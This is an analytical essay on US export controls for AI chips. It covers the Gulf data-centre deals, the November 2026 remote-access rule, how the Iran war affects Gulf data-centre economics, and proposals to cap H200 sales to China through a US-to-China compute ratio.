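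Analysts disagree about how much that would restore. The Center on Global Energy Policy called the 2025 deals "almost impossible to reverse", because adversaries can target chips and software once they are abroad. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy noted that AI chips last only three to five years, so buyers need to keep buying more. Both points hold, since Washington can refuse to sell the next generation of chips but cannot recover stolen model weights.

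### Chinese customers in Gulf data centres

One of the article's most serious complaints was that the limits on Chinese remote use had been lost, and for about four months it was right. The licence terms were gone, and American export controls did not yet include a general rule restricting remote access, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

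The November 2026 rule on remote access closed much of the gap. It applies to data centres "wherever located", and it sits in part 744 of the export regulations. Under the July rule, an Emirati approval does not override that part. G42 therefore needs a licence to supply more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s to a company with a Chinese parent. A data centre that was already doing so has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, under the 90-day deadline that Morrison Foerster describes.

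The result is close to what Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy asked for in May 2025. Meta would have needed about four years to train the largest Llama 3.1 model with 760 H100s, so small rentals stay unrestricted while serious training needs permission. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Licence conditions could still do more, because they can require a data centre to report on all its customers, whereas the new rule depends heavily on what exporters and operators know about their customers. Nobody outside the government can compare the two closely, because Commerce described the conditions on the November 2025 shipments only as "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Soliman, who supports the sales, asked Commerce to publish the conditions.

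### What the war did to the Gulf's advantage

The supporters' case also assumes that the Gulf is a good place to build. The July article in Just Security cites a cost model that two of its authors had published the month before. That model, in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. It puts the time from project approval to first operation at about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. This period starts when the developer has its main permits and a source of power, and ends roughly a year before the site reaches full capacity.

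Speed matters more than cheap energy. A site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month once fully running. In the American case, a year's delay costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of the project's value, while doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million.

The 22 months describe the UAE before the war with Iran. The authors then added two war scenarios:

| Scenario | Delay | Construction cost, without IT equipment | War insurance per year | Value compared with the United States |
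|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | Unchanged | None | About 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% higher | 0.5% of capital cost | About 1.7% lower |
| Long war | 1 year | 20% higher | 1% of capital cost | About 7.8% lower |

The insurance figures look low. The paper cites an estimate that the price of cover in the Gulf rose to $5 million for every $100 million insured after the fighting began. That 5% rate is five times the rate in the long-war scenario. Prices may have fallen since, and an owner might insure only part of a site, but if prices stayed near that level, the UAE would do worse than the table shows.

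Other uncertainties are just as large. In the same model, a 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to a data centre's value, more than the gap in the long-war case. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* found similar total costs in the two countries without counting differences in connection time. It also noted that nobody had built a data centre of 100 megawatts or more in the UAE. If so, the 22-month estimate must be based on announced schedules or smaller projects. The authors call their conclusions tentative and trust the trends more than any single figure.

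Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in early March 2026, and the servers were still offline in July, when missiles struck Bahrain again. Even so, Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that the Gulf's richest states are going ahead with their plans. Soliman (2026) writes in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that declaring those plans dead is misguided. Both may be right, since a government that wants an AI industry for strategic reasons can accept returns that would put off Amazon.

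### Why other countries want chips on their own soil

The Gulf states wanted protection as well as profit. Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations told Semafor that AI is "the mother of all insurance policies" because Washington has more reason to defend the Gulf if Google and Microsoft depend on it. The Iranian strikes suggest that this insurance doesn't deter attacks, though it may have helped the UAE get its July upgrade.

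Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy give broader reasons for a country to host computing power instead of renting it from abroad. A host government can tax a data centre, inspect it and require it to work with local companies. Its armed forces can run AI systems without fear that a foreign provider will cut them off in a crisis. They admit that hosting leaves a country far from independent, because the chips and usually the models still come from foreign companies, and a model that gets no updates soon falls behind. But they think a country or bloc with even a single-digit share of the world's computing power could do real damage by threatening to take it offline, much as oil producers can by threatening to cut supply.

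They make this argument to persuade democracies to build more and to work together. It applies equally to Abu Dhabi, which explains their worry about the Gulf. But American leverage also shrinks wherever the policy succeeds, because Canada or India could bargain with Washington too if it had large data centres of its own. They accept this loss of leverage with democratic partners, so their objection to the Gulf deals is as much about who the hosts are as about how many chips they get.

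A Just Security article predicts that Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states will ask for the status the UAE obtained. Outside the region, Washington must impose a licence requirement before it can bargain over removing it, as Phillips-Robins's 2025 article pointed out. The November 2026 rule created one for Malaysia and four other countries. In the same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower export-control status. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would ask Southeast Asian countries for better export-control laws and stricter enforcement. Malaysia is now in roughly the position the UAE was in in May 2025, with a licence requirement it wants removed, but it has much less money to offer and no part in the war with Iran.

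## How many AI chips to sell to China

Washington has let the Gulf states buy Nvidia's newest chips but still bars their sale to China, so the argument about China is over older, weaker chips. It began with the H20, which the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling to China in April 2025 and allowed again that summer. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the far stronger H200.

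### Refuse, sell older chips or limit the total

Several former officials thought the United States should not sell the H200 to China at all. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the New York Times that the decision to allow sales was "nuts". Chris McGuire, formerly of the State Department, called it "a transformational moment for U.S. technology policy". Rush Doshi, who had worked on China at the National Security Council, thought it was "possibly decisive in the AI race", because China is already strong in engineering and electricity generation. If chips are China's main shortage, selling them gives away the American advantage. Refusing to sell also spares officials from having to work out how many chips China already has.

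The administration wanted to sell China chips that were some way behind the best. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had defended H20 sales by saying that China was getting only Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. Officials argued that Nvidia would take customers from Chinese chipmakers, depriving them of the revenue and feedback they need to improve. Nvidia, which had a lot of money at stake, agreed. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

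In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, Phillips-Robins (2025) called the decision to allow H200 sales "strategically baffling", since Trump had won a trade truce from Xi Jinping six weeks earlier without offering any chips. But he argued that the number of chips sold matters far more than which chips they are. Most of the world's largest AI clusters still ran on H200s and H100s, so enough older chips could support very good AI models. Developers also need many chips for research, which took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. He thought several million H200s could upend the AI race between the US and China. A few hundred thousand would help the companies that bought them, but many would only replace chips that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled or rented.

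### A target for the compute ratio

Phillips-Robins and Noah Tan turned this argument into a proposal in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (AI Frontiers, 2026). They would cap exports to keep the compute ratio, which is total American AI compute divided by total Chinese AI compute, at around 8 or 9 to 1. They estimate that the ratio is between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1.

Their proposal revives the older idea of a relative lead. Until 2022 the United States generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies, and the 2018 controls on chipmaking equipment covered only a few recent machines. Sullivan then made the goal the largest possible lead. The second Trump administration has gone back to a relative lead, and Phillips-Robins and Tan take this as given. Their proposal is therefore second-best advice on how to sell chips with less damage, and doesn't try to show that selling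 is better than refusing.

They would also bar the sale of any chip better than the best one China can make in commercial quantities. This would rule out the H200 for now. It has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth, and Huawei doesn't expect to match it until late 2027. A limit on each chip would also account for memory. The ratio already gives a stronger chip more weight, but it counts only processing power.

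*U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its total processing performance is below 21,000, about a third above the H200's, and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Sales to China are capped at half of American sales, counting shipments of the identical chip since its launch. The rule covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to go there for testing first, and the government charges a 25% tariff when they arrive.

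That cap compares sales of one product in two countries. It doesn't count Huawei's output, smuggled chips or the chips either country already has. Each new chip model that qualifies also gets its own allowance. Phillips-Robins and Tan think the cap could allow as many as 2 million H200s.

An example with invented numbers shows how different the two limits are. Suppose the United States has 10 million H100-equivalents and China has 1 million, and count each H200 as one H100-equivalent. The allowance is the American stock divided by the target ratio, minus the Chinese stock. For a target of 8 to 1, that is 10 million ÷ 8 − 1 million, or 250,000 chips.

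| H200s sold to China | Chinese stock afterwards | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 10 to 1 |
| 111,000 | 1,111,000 | 9 to 1 |
| 250,000 | 1,250,000 | 8 to 1 |
| 600,000 | 1,600,000 | 6.3 to 1 |
| 2,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 3.3 to 1 |

The effect of selling chips to China depends heavily on how many each country already has. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that Phillips-Robins cites, estimated that without restrictions China would buy more than 2 million chips in a year, and that the American advantage would fall from over 10 times to between 1.2 and 5 times. If the US started with 2.7 million chips and China with 270,000, selling China 2 million would reduce the ratio to 1.2.

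A fixed ratio also lets China's total grow as fast as America's. If the American stock in the example doubled to 20 million H100-equivalents, China could have 2.5 million at 8 to 1. Someone worried about losing the commercial race may accept that, but there is less reason to accept it if the worry is what the Chinese military could do with the chips, because the American lead doesn't make them any less useful. Phillips-Robins and Tan mention military systems and intelligence analysis as reasons to limit older chips, but their ratio doesn't cap China's total.

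Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, has proposed a stricter version. He would allow exports only while American data-centre compute is at least 10 times China's, which would rule out any exports in the example.

### The trouble with measuring China's compute

Both versions require an estimate of the Chinese stock, and the uncertainty is large compared with the allowance. Phillips-Robins and Tan think the current ratio is likely between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. If China has 1 million chips, a target of 8 to 1 would allow sales of 125,000 at the low end of that range and 500,000 at the high end. Moolenaar's floor of 10 to 1 would allow none at the low end and 200,000 at the high end. Because the current ratio is so uncertain, the choice between 8 to 1 and 10 to 1 matters less than it seems.

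One difficulty is that estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. AI Frontiers contrasts the Trump administration's estimate that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025 with SemiAnalysis's estimate of about 800,000, a difference of 600,000 chips. An Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of an H200's processing power, so 600,000 of them equal roughly 450,000 H100-equivalents, well over the allowance in the example.

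The two estimates may also count different things. The article says both are for Ascend chips but doesn't say which models they include. The Ascend line includes the older 910B and the 910C, which combines two processors in one package. If SemiAnalysis counted processors and the government counted finished 910Cs, SemiAnalysis's 800,000 processors would make 400,000 chips. The gap would then shrink to about 150,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than the allowance but more than half of it.

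Smuggling could matter even more. SemiAnalysis's high estimate was that restricted Nvidia chips in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. If they were all Blackwells, with 500,000 chips per gigawatt and each chip worth 2.5 H100s, they would equal nearly 1.9 million H100s. The total would be lower if many of the chips were older, but a plausible error in this estimate could still use up any allowance.

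Phillips-Robins and Tan admit most of this. They object to Moolenaar's plan to have the intelligence agencies estimate the ratio once a year, because those agencies aren't set up for commercial analysis and one mistake would affect a whole year of orders. They would combine intelligence with industry data and choose "how to be wrong". A government that mainly fears Chinese progress should pick a higher ratio, and one that mainly fears hurting American companies should pick a lower one. This is sensible, but it leaves a lot of room for lobbying, because an official who wants more sales can ask for a lower estimate of Chinese compute without arguing for a lower target.

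### Who held back the H200s

In December 2025, Phillips-Robins expected only a trickle of chips to reach China. He thought the US government would make a big announcement and then approve sales slowly, as it had in the Gulf, because four departments would argue over licences and every Chinese provocation would be a reason to pause.

Deliveries were close to the number he expected. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August, ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 H200s each (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*).

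But by May, Washington had already approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. If all ten had that allowance, Washington had licensed up to a million H200s, which would bring the ratio in the example down to 5 to 1.

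The Chinese government was the main obstacle. It told companies in the summer that they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and that it wanted them to use Chinese chips to run finished models. By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

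On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

These figures are hard to reconcile. In late 2025, an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 on China's unofficial market, or $38,000 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 63,000 chips, or about 125,000 at half the price. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sales yet, or the two sources may have overstated the stockpile.

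If the stockpile is real, it changes how useful the forecast is. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so these chips have already completed the export that an American licence controls. Beijing could admit them at any time, and in the example they would push the ratio down to 6.3, well below the target. Phillips-Robins was right about the number of chips but mostly wrong about the reason. He expected some friction, mentioning a report that China's Ministry of State Security might make buyers explain why Huawei's products wouldn't meet their needs. But he thought many companies would get permission, since Beijing had been asking for these chips for years.

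The same mistake weakens his advice on leverage. He suggested that Commerce hold back each approval until China made progress on something Washington wanted, such as shipments of rare earths. Chinese companies would gladly have bought more H200s, but their government was turning the chips away, so Washington couldn't get much from it in return for approving sales.

### Do sales slow Chinese chipmaking?

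Beijing's behaviour supports part of the Trump administration's argument. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks China would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better American hardware, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). That policy makes most sense if Chinese officials believe H200s would take customers from Huawei, as American officials hoped. But China can also block the imports, and then H200s can't take those customers. Phillips-Robins had pointed out that China's drive for self-sufficiency is much older than the chip controls and that the government would make companies keep buying from Huawei.

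Imports are also unlikely to take much business from Huawei during a shortage. The unofficial price of an H200 server roughly tripled in the year to October 2026. When chips are that scarce, Chinese suppliers can probably sell everything they make, so imported chips mostly add to China's total supply. American sales would do more to slow Chinese chipmaking once domestic production caught up with demand, which seems unlikely to happen soon. Phillips-Robins cites estimates that American companies would make at least 20 times as much processing power as Chinese producers in 2025 and at least 50 times as much in 2026.

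Supporters of sales can answer that refusing to sell leaves Huawei with a protected market. Huang said the controls had cut Nvidia's share of Chinese AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. Chinese companies that have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips may not come back, even if Washington later loosens the controls. This is a good argument for keeping some customers on American hardware, as the ratio proposal tries to do, but that doesn't require selling 2 million H200s.

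### Is compute what holds Chinese developers back?

All three positions assume that more chips would help Chinese AI companies, and those companies' orders support this. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, a workstation card that American rules allow Nvidia to sell to them, for over $35 billion. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) adds that total Chinese orders exceeded 6 million, and that buyers might get only 5% to 10% of what they ordered. Companies don't usually compete for a weaker product unless they can't get enough of the better one. They plan to use the cards mainly to run finished models, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, so the orders are better evidence of a shortage of chips for serving customers than for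 training models.

The January cap doesn't cover the cards, because it applies only to the more powerful chips that qualify for case-by-case review. A compute ratio would count both.

The main evidence on the other side is that Chinese developers have made powerful models and won customers without easy access to American chips, though they have had more of these chips than the rules intended. DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that arrived before the October 2023 controls. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, suggests this may have happened in data centres outside China. If these accounts are right, the quality of Chinese models is weak evidence that compute doesn't matter.

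Beijing's refusal is harder to explain. If it thought a lack of chips was leaving its AI companies badly behind, it would probably not leave 600,000 H200s in warehouses. It may be willing to accept slower progress now in exchange for independence later, or it may have counted on its companies renting chips abroad. The second explanation can be partly tested, because the November 2026 rule on remote access restricts such rentals. If Beijing starts letting H200s in during 2027, lost access abroad is a likely reason.

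### Allies and chipmaking machines

For years Washington has asked Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to give up business in China because technology controls protect their shared security. Phillips-Robins warned that they may wonder why they should keep giving up that business while Nvidia sells H200s to China. He thought the administration's own plan needed their help, because if it wanted to weaken Chinese chipmakers by taking their customers, it should also make it harder for those chipmakers to get machines. He favoured a recommendation from Moolenaar's committee to stop all sales to China of deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines, which print the fine patterns on advanced chips. At the time, only some Chinese companies were barred from buying them. ASML makes the machines, so the Dutch government would have to agree.

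This was a prediction in December 2025, and events since then are mixed evidence for it. Few H200s have reached the mainland, so an ally can't easily say that American sales have transformed Chinese AI. But allied governments can see that Washington licensed the sales and Beijing stopped most of them, so the American request that they make sacrifices is no more convincing.

Phillips-Robins and Tan don't address this problem in their April proposal. Under a limit of 250,000 chips, Nvidia could still sell to China while ASML faced demands to sell less. Their ratio also depends on how the allies respond to those demands, because Chinese factories with better machines would make more chips, and each one would reduce the number American companies could sell.
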